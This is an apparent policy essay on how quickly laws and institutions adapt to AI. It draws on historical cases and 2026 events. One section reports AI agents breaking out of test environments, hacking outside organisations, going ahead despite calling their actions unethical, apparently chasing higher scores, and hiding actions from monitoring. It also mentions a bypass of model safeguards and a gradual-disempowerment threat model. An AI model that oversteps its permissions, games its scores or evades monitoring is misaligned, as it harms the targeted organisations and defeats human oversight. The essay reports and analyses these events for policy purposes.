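Congress has been working on a compulsory system. On 4 June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, they turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act. Its provisions include independent audits, incident reports and a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER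 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats then take control of both houses, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that many new bills are coming. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter complaining that the Senate is acting too slowly and urging the next majority leader to have a plan on the first day. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) describes the reply from Van Hollen, who is running for that post. His plan would require independent evaluation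 of leading AI companies and make developers legally liable.

More attention will help, but it has not been enough before. Chuck Schumer led the Senate's last big effort on AI in 2023, and no general AI law followed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame the decision to do much of the work behind closed doors. Disagreement about what to regulate was probably at least as important. President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, could also veto a bill.

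If Congress passes a law in July 2027 and an agency then has to write the detailed rules, they would be ready in February 2032 at OSHA's pace for rules with deadlines, or in April 2035 at its average pace. If Congress instead writes the duties into the law itself, as California did, they could apply within three months. How a bill is drafted may therefore matter more over the next few years than whether it passes in the spring or the autumn. A federal law could also delay audits by replacing Illinois's with national ones that start later.

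### Schools and social insurance

Some plans depend on institutions that need new staff, money and habits as well as new rules. England's school computing curriculum is a useful example because ministers wanted it and faced little organised opposition.

In January 2012, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Shut Down or Restart?*, a report criticising how schools taught computing. The same month, the government announced that it would scrap the old curriculum, which concentrated on using office software. In September 2013 it published a new one, which included programming from the age of five. Schools had to teach it from September 2014, two years and eight months after the announcement.

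Many schools had nobody who could teach it well. The Royal Society's 2017 follow-up, *After the Reboot*, found that more than half of English secondary schools still did not offer the computer science exam that pupils can take at 16. The first pupils to have the whole curriculum started at five in September 2014 and finished their compulsory lessons in 2025, 13 years after the decision. If people work from 16 to 66 and every year group is the same size, people who had the whole curriculum will make up half of the workforce in 2050.

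If an AI curriculum followed the same timetable from January 2027, it would reach classrooms in September 2029, and the first pupils taught it for all 11 years would leave school in 2040. Schools can teach a short course on AI much sooner, covering simpler lessons such as distrusting a cloned voice. But a plan that depends on a generation educated for an AI economy would have to wait until the 2040s.

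Social insurance can take even longer to reach everyone. South Korea passed a health insurance law in 1963, but joining was voluntary and few people did. In 1977 the government made insurance compulsory for firms with more than 500 workers. It then added smaller firms in steps, the rural self-employed in 1988, and the urban self-employed in 1989. This completed the system 12 years after the first mandate and 26 years after the first law. Guy Carrin and Chris James (2005) compared eight countries that achieved universal health insurance this way and found that it took from 20 years in Costa Rica to 127 in Germany. They chose only countries that had finished, so the range leaves out those still trying.

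South Korea insured the self-employed last because their contributions were harder to collect. A large firm can deduct contributions from thousands of wages at once, but an official has to find each street trader and estimate what they earn. A new scheme to insure people against losing work to AI would probably have the same problem with freelance translators and illustrators, who are among the most exposed.

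### Whether delay does any good

Waiting lets lawmakers learn what they are regulating. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, its new AI law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. The EU would then have had to reopen a law that companies had just spent money to comply with. Early rules can also favor large firms, which can afford lawyers, and so make it harder for safer competitors to enter the market.

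But lawmakers gain from a delay only if they use it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the postponement despite considering the AI Act excessive, particularly its demands on high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. Industries have also used the speed of innovation as an excuse to avoid rules. Torreggiani and colleagues, citing the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, write that steam-age industrialists argued that rapid progress made rules obsolete, while boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

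Delay does the most damage when the harm cannot be undone. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after people breathe in the dust, so a ban cannot protect those already exposed. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, estimates 500,000 asbestos deaths in six West European countries by 2029. Most of those deaths were already unavoidable when Britain banned white asbestos. Similarly, a government cannot recall a dangerous AI model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

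Histories of ignored warnings are somewhat one-sided because they seldom cover warnings that proved wrong. The European Environment Agency, which recognises that regulators can be too restrictive as well as too permissive, included a review of 88 alleged false alarms in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The reviewers judged only four to be genuine false alarms, and many of the others were real risks or still unresolved. This suggests that regulators rarely act on baseless warnings, although the agency that published the review favours precaution, and the review offers little evidence on how often a justified rule's burdens outweighed its benefits.

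The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this trade-off. Governments acted on incomplete evidence, but they started with a modest cut and made it easy to tighten. Collingridge also recommended choices that are easy to correct. For AI, that favours starting with incident reports and audits, which are easy to abandon and help lawmakers learn what to do next. This approach works less well against a danger that arrives suddenly. The Protocol's members had five years to move from a partial cut to an early phase-out, and ozone loss did not accelerate during the negotiations.

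## What allowed some societies to change within months or a few years?

American carmakers stopped building cars nine weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 2020, millions of office workers started working from home within a month, and drug companies produced vaccines against a new virus within a year. Societies can therefore change faster than they did with smoking and asbestos, which took decades. But the fast changes relied on slow work that people had done before the emergency, so planners who count only the months after an emergency begins will overestimate how quickly a society can respond to the next one.

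### COVID-19

On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, gave its first volunteer an experimental vaccine on 16 March. British regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence came out. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

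Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. They took thirty years to develop if counted from 1990, when researchers showed that mouse cells would follow such instructions. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that stopped mRNA from provoking severe inflammation. By 2018, regulators had approved a drug that travels through the body in droplets of fat similar to those in the vaccines, and scientists studying the related disease MERS had worked out how to hold the MERS virus's spike protein in a useful shape.

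The US government shortened the last step by ordering hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could start mass production while the trials were still running.

People changed their behaviour even faster. Americans worked about 7% of paid days from home in 2019 and more than 60% in the spring of 2020, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). They already had laptops and fast internet connections, which few homes had in 2000. Fear of COVID-19 seems to have mattered more than the law. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2020) used phone location data to compare businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but stay-at-home orders accounted for only seven of those percentage points.

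A change driven by fear can fade as the fear does. A survey of 14 countries led by Anna Petherick found that people kept their distance less as 2020 went on, although more of them wore masks, which takes less effort. Remote work lasted better because many people liked it, settling at about 28% of paid days by 2023.

Vaccination was slower and very uneven. A tenth of Americans had received a first dose by early February 2021 and half by late May, but the share didn't reach 73% until the end of the year. It levelled off at about 81%, and took about 11 months to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of that level. Only 17% of Americans took the updated booster offered in autumn 2022. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received any dose by the end of 2021.

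### American industry, 1940–43

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 that year, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and nearly 86,000 in 1943. Car production fell from more than three million in 1941 to 139 in 1943. Defence spending rose from under 2% of the economy to 37% in three years.

The government could compel this change and paid for much of it. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt set up in January 1942, could ban civilian products and decide which factories got steel. The government financed about two-thirds of the new plant and equipment, so manufacturers risked little of their own money. A handful of companies made most of the country's cars, so officials could negotiate with all of them together.

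American mobilisation was well under way before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. British and French orders had led aircraft companies to expand, and the army had placed small trial contracts so that manufacturers could practise making weapons. Aircraft output tripled between 1940 and 1941, while the United States was still at peace. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so factories could hire without taking people from other work.

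Some American war production was still slow to start. Ford began building its giant bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941 to make an aircraft that another company had already designed. The first complete bomber came out in autumn 1942, and the factory did not reach its target of one an hour until 1944. The economic historian Alexander Field has found that manufacturing became less productive during the war, because firms had to learn to make unfamiliar things amid constant shortages. The United States got an enormous quantity of weapons quickly, but few governments would accept such shortages and lost productivity in peacetime.

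### The Year 2000 repair

Early computers had little memory, so programmers stored years as two digits. In 1999, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did nothing until the mid-1990s.

Programmers could fix the Year 2000 problem by storing all four digits of the year, or by telling the program to read 00 to 49 as years in the 2000s. It was harder to find every date in millions of lines of old code and test the result. In May 1997, 21% of the US government's most important systems were ready, and by the end of March 1999, 92% were. Those figures imply that readiness rose from 10% to 90% in 2.2 years, about half the time the same rise took for hybrid corn among Iowa's farmers. The US Commerce Department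 estimated that the country spent about $100 billion in total.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the effort to fix the Y2K bug was needed. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that did little also had few problems, and concluded that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries relied less on old custom-written software, and that everyone benefited when suppliers repaired their products for more demanding customers. Some failures did occur. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome.

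The defenders are probably right about banks and government payments, where thousands of errors would have appeared at once and few people could fix them. Quiggin's argument is stronger for schools, small shops and household equipment. Nobody can settle the question fully, since no large economy that depended on old software chose to do nothing.

The fixed deadline explains much of the speed of the Y2K repairs. Managers could postpone almost any other software project, but everyone knew that these repairs would be useless if they were finished in February 2000. Hardly any AI risk has a date that all sides accept.

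### Cockpit doors after September 11

Hijackers took over four American airliners on 11 September 2001. Congress passed an aviation security law within ten weeks, and by the end of the year airlines had fitted temporary bars and locks to most cockpit doors. The Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until 9 April 2003 to install doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry. By then, 19 months after the attack, almost all American passenger planes had the new doors. Congress contributed about $100 million toward the cost.

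Engineers had little to invent, because the Israeli airline El Al already flew with reinforced cockpit doors. There were more than a hundred hijackings of American airliners between 1968 and 1972, but most hijackers wanted to be flown somewhere, so crews had learned to cooperate. That norm changed faster than the doors did. On September 11, 2001, passengers on the fourth plane heard by phone what had happened to the others and attacked their hijackers about 70 minutes after the first crash.

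Later steps were slower without the same urgency. A cockpit door does not protect the pilots while it is open, so Congress told the FAA in 2018 to require a second barrier on new planes, but the FAA did not issue that rule until 2023. The stronger doors created a new danger. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

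### A visible threat that changed little

These four cases are famous because change followed. Disasters that led to little change are easier to forget, but they are a fairer test of whether alarm leads societies to act.

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, roughly the share who now want guardrails on AI. In April 2013, a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, a month after another school massacre in Uvalde, Texas.

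After a shooting killed 35 people in 1996, Australia's national and state governments agreed within 12 days to ban most semi-automatic rifles, and then bought back about 650,000 guns. The American public was just as horrified by the Sandy Hook shooting, but opponents in the Senate could block a federal law. New York, where supporters of stricter laws had the votes, tightened its gun laws within a month.

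The table gives a rough judgment of each case on five features that might explain its speed.

| Case | Visible threat | Deadline | Few decision-makers | Ready solution | Money or power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID distancing and remote work | Yes | No | No | Yes | Some |
| COVID vaccines | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| American industry, 1940–43 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
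| Year 2000 repair | No, only a prediction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly firms' own money |
| Cockpit doors | Yes | Yes, set by regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US gun laws after Sandy Hook | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Societies can change quickly without a visible threat, since nobody could see the Year 2000 problem before it happened. A visible threat is also not enough, as the failure to pass background checks after Sandy Hook showed. A ready solution comes closer to being necessary. Every fast change had most of one, but so did the supporters of background checks, who lacked the votes to enact it. A deadline helped where there was one, and millions of separate decision-makers still moved quickly when each had a strong reason to. Six cases are too few to determine how much each feature contributes, particularly when five are successes.

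### Would a serious AI incident bring a fast response?

Some people who accept that laws and institutions usually change slowly expect a frightening incident to speed them up for AI. American politics offers some evidence for this. Solender (2026) finds in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two parties now cooperate mostly in crises. In the two years after the pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, $280 billion for semiconductors and research, and the 2022 gun law. Advanced AI also has few decision-makers, because a handful of companies build the leading models.

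There are three main objections. People may disagree about what an incident means because each side interprets it to fit what it already believed. The warning may come too late, either because nobody notices the early signs or because the first clear incident does irreversible harm. Governments may also act quickly but choose a poor measure because they use whatever powers they already have. Events in 2026 partly test all three objections.

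### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

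Officials could act so fast because they already had the power. Under a 2018 export law, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Also, only one company had to agree to the order, and switching off a model requires no new technology.

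The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, and that the few minor software flaws it exposed were already known to the government and could be found by rival models. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness". The government has published too little for outsiders to judge who was right.

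The ban on foreigners was poorly suited to the problem, whichever side was right. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the ban shut out some of Anthropic's own researchers, who might have helped to fix it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban also covered people defending computer networks in allied countries. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government partly relented on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The episode lasted 18 days.

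Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Rozenshtein also thinks Congress needs to write proper standards. The Center for American Progress argues that the order in effect turned a voluntary arrangement for vetting models into a licensing system. If so, the threat of another letter may influence companies long after the first one lapsed.

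The order is strong evidence that a government can stop a model within hours, but much weaker evidence that societies can adapt quickly. It changed only who could use the AI, and hospitals and power companies were no better protected on 1 July than on 12 June.

### After the agents broke out

A more public warning came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and Torreggiani and colleagues report that some recognised their actions as unethical but went ahead. Other companies then found similar cases. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations, Meta's model one and Google's three. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

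Even so, people disagreed about what had happened. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. According to Torreggiani and colleagues, a United Nations panel of scientists considered the Hugging Face break-in among the clearest signs so far that people might lose control of AI. Critics of the industry blamed careless security, and there was evidence for that too, since a faulty test set-up had let Meta's model reach the internet. Both explanations could be true, but they are reasons for different measures. Better-sealed test environments would deal with careless security. If the agents were breaking rules to get a higher score, as METR thinks, companies also have reason to change how they train AI.

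The warnings also came late. Google's model hacked its three targets in May, but the company confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper asked. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics site on 18 June, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Neither delay did irreversible damage, as far as anyone knows, but a model that had copied itself elsewhere or helped to make a weapon could have done great harm in three months.

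AI companies reacted first. OpenAI halted training in July and again in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that during the second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred models in training from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after it had stopped. Later that month, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problem, but they had not verified this.

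Members of Congress wrote bills quickly but were slow to vote on them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models. A bill on security standards for AI agents followed in September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). But the House left for a six-week election recess without acting, and by the end of September talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At a hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley was still proposing a future bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

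The White House chose an agreement with the industry instead. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported its launch on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Congress passed its aviation law in almost the same time after September 11, but that law was binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. On 3 December, the six companies in the accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

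If the companies keep to those dates, auditors will be working a year or more before Illinois's law requires any. That would be a remarkably quick change, partly because so few companies are involved. But the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and no law penalizes a company that misses the deadline. The break-ins may not be the only cause of the accord. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that the companies' products could endanger humanity, and an election was approaching.

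So far, the incidents have changed AI companies more than the organisations their agents attacked. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each has to check its own systems. During its September tests, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Once the new version came out, companies that used Brotli still had to install it.

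The 2026 break-ins did not move Congress to act, but nobody is known to have died in them, and a disaster as visible as September 11 might have broken the deadlock. If there is another incident, at least more of the drafting will already be done. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

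They consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast those companies increase their models' abilities. Officials would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Officials could shorten that wait by writing the technical standards and training evaluators before the bill passes.

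## Does AI progress speed adaptation up or outrun it?

AI now finds software flaws and designs drug molecules far faster than people could a few years ago, but people still have to check and install the software fixes and run the clinical trials. AI therefore speeds up some parts of adaptation but has little effect on others, while AI itself keeps improving.

### A moving target

A seat belt fitted in 1968 would still protect a driver today because the danger it guards against has stayed the same. AI changes while people adjust to it, so they may finish preparing for one generation of models after the next has come out. For example, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in version 148 of its Firefox browser. Two versions later it tried the more capable Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project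 Glasswing* (2026). The older model had presumably missed most of them.

The distance between what an institution is ready for and what the newest AI can do depends on how long the institution takes to adjust, L, and how long AI's time horizon takes to double, d:

Gap = 2^(L/d)

Kinniment and colleagues report that the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 100-fold, or 6.7 doublings, while an institution takes two years to adjust. If a ministry starts preparing today for models with a 27-hour horizon and finishes in December 2028, the best models will by then have a horizon of about 2,700 hours, more than a working year.

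| Time to adjust | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gap if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

Cutting the ministry's two years to one reduces the gap from 100-fold to 10-fold. But the gap depends only on the ratio of L to d, so if AI makes both the ministry and AI progress twice as fast, the gap is still 100-fold. AI helps institutions catch up only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic 1.7-fold, and few ministries could claim a similar speedup in their own work.

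A 100-fold longer horizon does not mean 100 times as much harm. A criminal needs a cloned voice only for a phone call of a few minutes, and a bank that delays suspicious transfers protects its customers whichever model made the voice. In other cases, harm may rise suddenly. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes an expert 40 hours, little might change when the horizon grows from one hour to ten, but growth from 20 hours to 80 could make the attack routine. The trend is also based mostly on software tasks with checkable answers, so other abilities may be growing more slowly.

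Most attackers don't have the newest models either. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the best models at hacking (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). An institution with a two-year lag is therefore 17 to 20 months behind criminals who use open-weight models, a 26- to 47-fold gap. The delay before a new capability becomes widely available, sometimes called the adaptation buffer, is shrinking. The institute previously estimated it at six to ten months.

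### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is the best place to see whether AI speeds up adaptation, because companies publish counts of the flaws they repair. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before criminals had anything similar. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

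Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by 10 November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft partly credits AI for the increase.

It is much less clear whether these repairs have prevented attacks. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but attackers had exploited only 21 of them, compared with 23 the year before. Microsoft may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or attackers might never have used them. The security company VulnCheck leans towards the second explanation. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two.

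Progress has been slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). In an average week between those dates, maintainers received about 150 new reports and released about 23 fixes. The number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

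Maintainers plainly cannot repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, but VulnCheck is too harsh when it calls 217 fixes "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure counts only the flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while maintainers have released repairs for 629. Neither figure includes what Microsoft and other partners fix in their own products. Some reports were also only weeks old, because Anthropic had opened a scanning service to open-source projects in October.

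Human work slows the process at nearly every step. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. They judged 94% of those to be real, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from the scanning service. In September, the foundation behind much of the web's JavaScript software stopped all security work for almost three weeks to give its volunteers a rest, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

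Companies move faster when they repair their own code. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers, according to Anthropic. Checking reports more carefully before sending them also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

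A patch protects nobody until people install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch other flaws. Its data end in February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so the delay may have changed.

Attackers benefit from AI too. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but a programmer quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, found that AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which Google believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that had no fix. Google found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely. In July, a VulnCheck researcher still thought AI was helping people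 find flaws more than it was helping them attack, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

### Medicine, government and schools

AI has helped drug designers make gains. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says its AI-designed candidates are ready for formal safety studies after 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its results came out more than four years after Insilico picked the molecule.

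Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Faster design alone would not achieve that. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out, and American regulators authorised it 340 days later, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. AI might save far more time on diseases for which nobody knows what to design. In 2025, for example, Stanford researchers reported that a team of AI agents had designed 92 small antibody fragments against the coronavirus, two of which looked promising against newer variants in laboratory tests.

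The evidence from government is mostly about office work. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant said it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. A separate evaluation by Britain's business department found no evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. In 2025 the government also tested a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, using about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool's results were close to those of human officials, and estimated that wider use could save 75,000 days of work a year. Officials would still have to give the public time to respond, often 12 weeks.

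AI tutors can teach well over short periods, but results depend heavily on their design. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the drop in exam scores. Neither trial tested whether a country can retrain its workforce this way.

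Most of these trials used models from 2024, so today's models might do better. But better models would not shorten a 12-week consultation or a clinical trial that has to follow patients for a year.

### How much time the human steps take

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. If a process takes T years, and AI makes a share f of it s times faster, the new time is:

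New time = T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose AI makes 60% of a ten-year process ten times faster. Those six years shrink to 0.6, but the other four years of human work remain, so the process still takes 4.6 years. Making AI's part a hundred times faster, rather than ten, would reduce the total only to 4.06 years. Halving the human part instead would reduce it to 2.6 years, so at that point governments would gain more from changing their procedures than from buying better AI.

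The American workplace safety rules that took 93 months on average needed 39 of those months after they were proposed. If AI made everything before the proposal ten times faster, a rule would still take about 44 months, so one begun now would be ready in August 2030.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think the human steps in adaptation could become a severe problem within a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask readers to imagine that all the scientific, technological and political developments from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would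 probably have been quite different and much riskier.

If technology and people had both sped up tenfold, history would have been the same, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up much more than people do, and compare this to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would still limit good decisions. For example, in 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

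Their forecast of a century's progress in a decade relies on AI doing most of the research. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are similar in size, research should speed up enormously. This is plausible, but nobody has yet observed such a speed-up. They also expect much less acceleration in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, even though vaccines and medicines are among the defences people would most want quickly.

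People can also change the human steps, as vaccine makers did in 2020 when they began mass production before their trials had ended. Amdahl's formula leaves out such changes because it holds the human part fixed. It can also overestimate the speedup, because AI can add to the human work. Open-source maintainers, for example, have more work than before because they receive so many AI reports.

### Could AI weaken a society's ability to correct itself?

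The argument so far is based on the assumption that governments and firms want to fix what harms people. They often want to because they need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this need without any AI system seizing power.

People influence governments and firms deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and firms need them. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Workers have earned around 60% of America's national income for over a century, so firms depend largely on workers as customers.

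Competition could then weaken each of these ties. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its army and civil service may fall behind a rival. If governments get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies, they could have less need of their citizens' consent, like states that get most of their money from oil exports. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write and carry out laws that few voters could understand. Such a government might be able to draft a law in a day but have little reason to draft the laws its citizens needed.

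Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice they are losing influence to AI and still fail to stop it, because companies profiting from automation would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did. They also doubt that one institution would keep another in check. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor but more dependent on the state.

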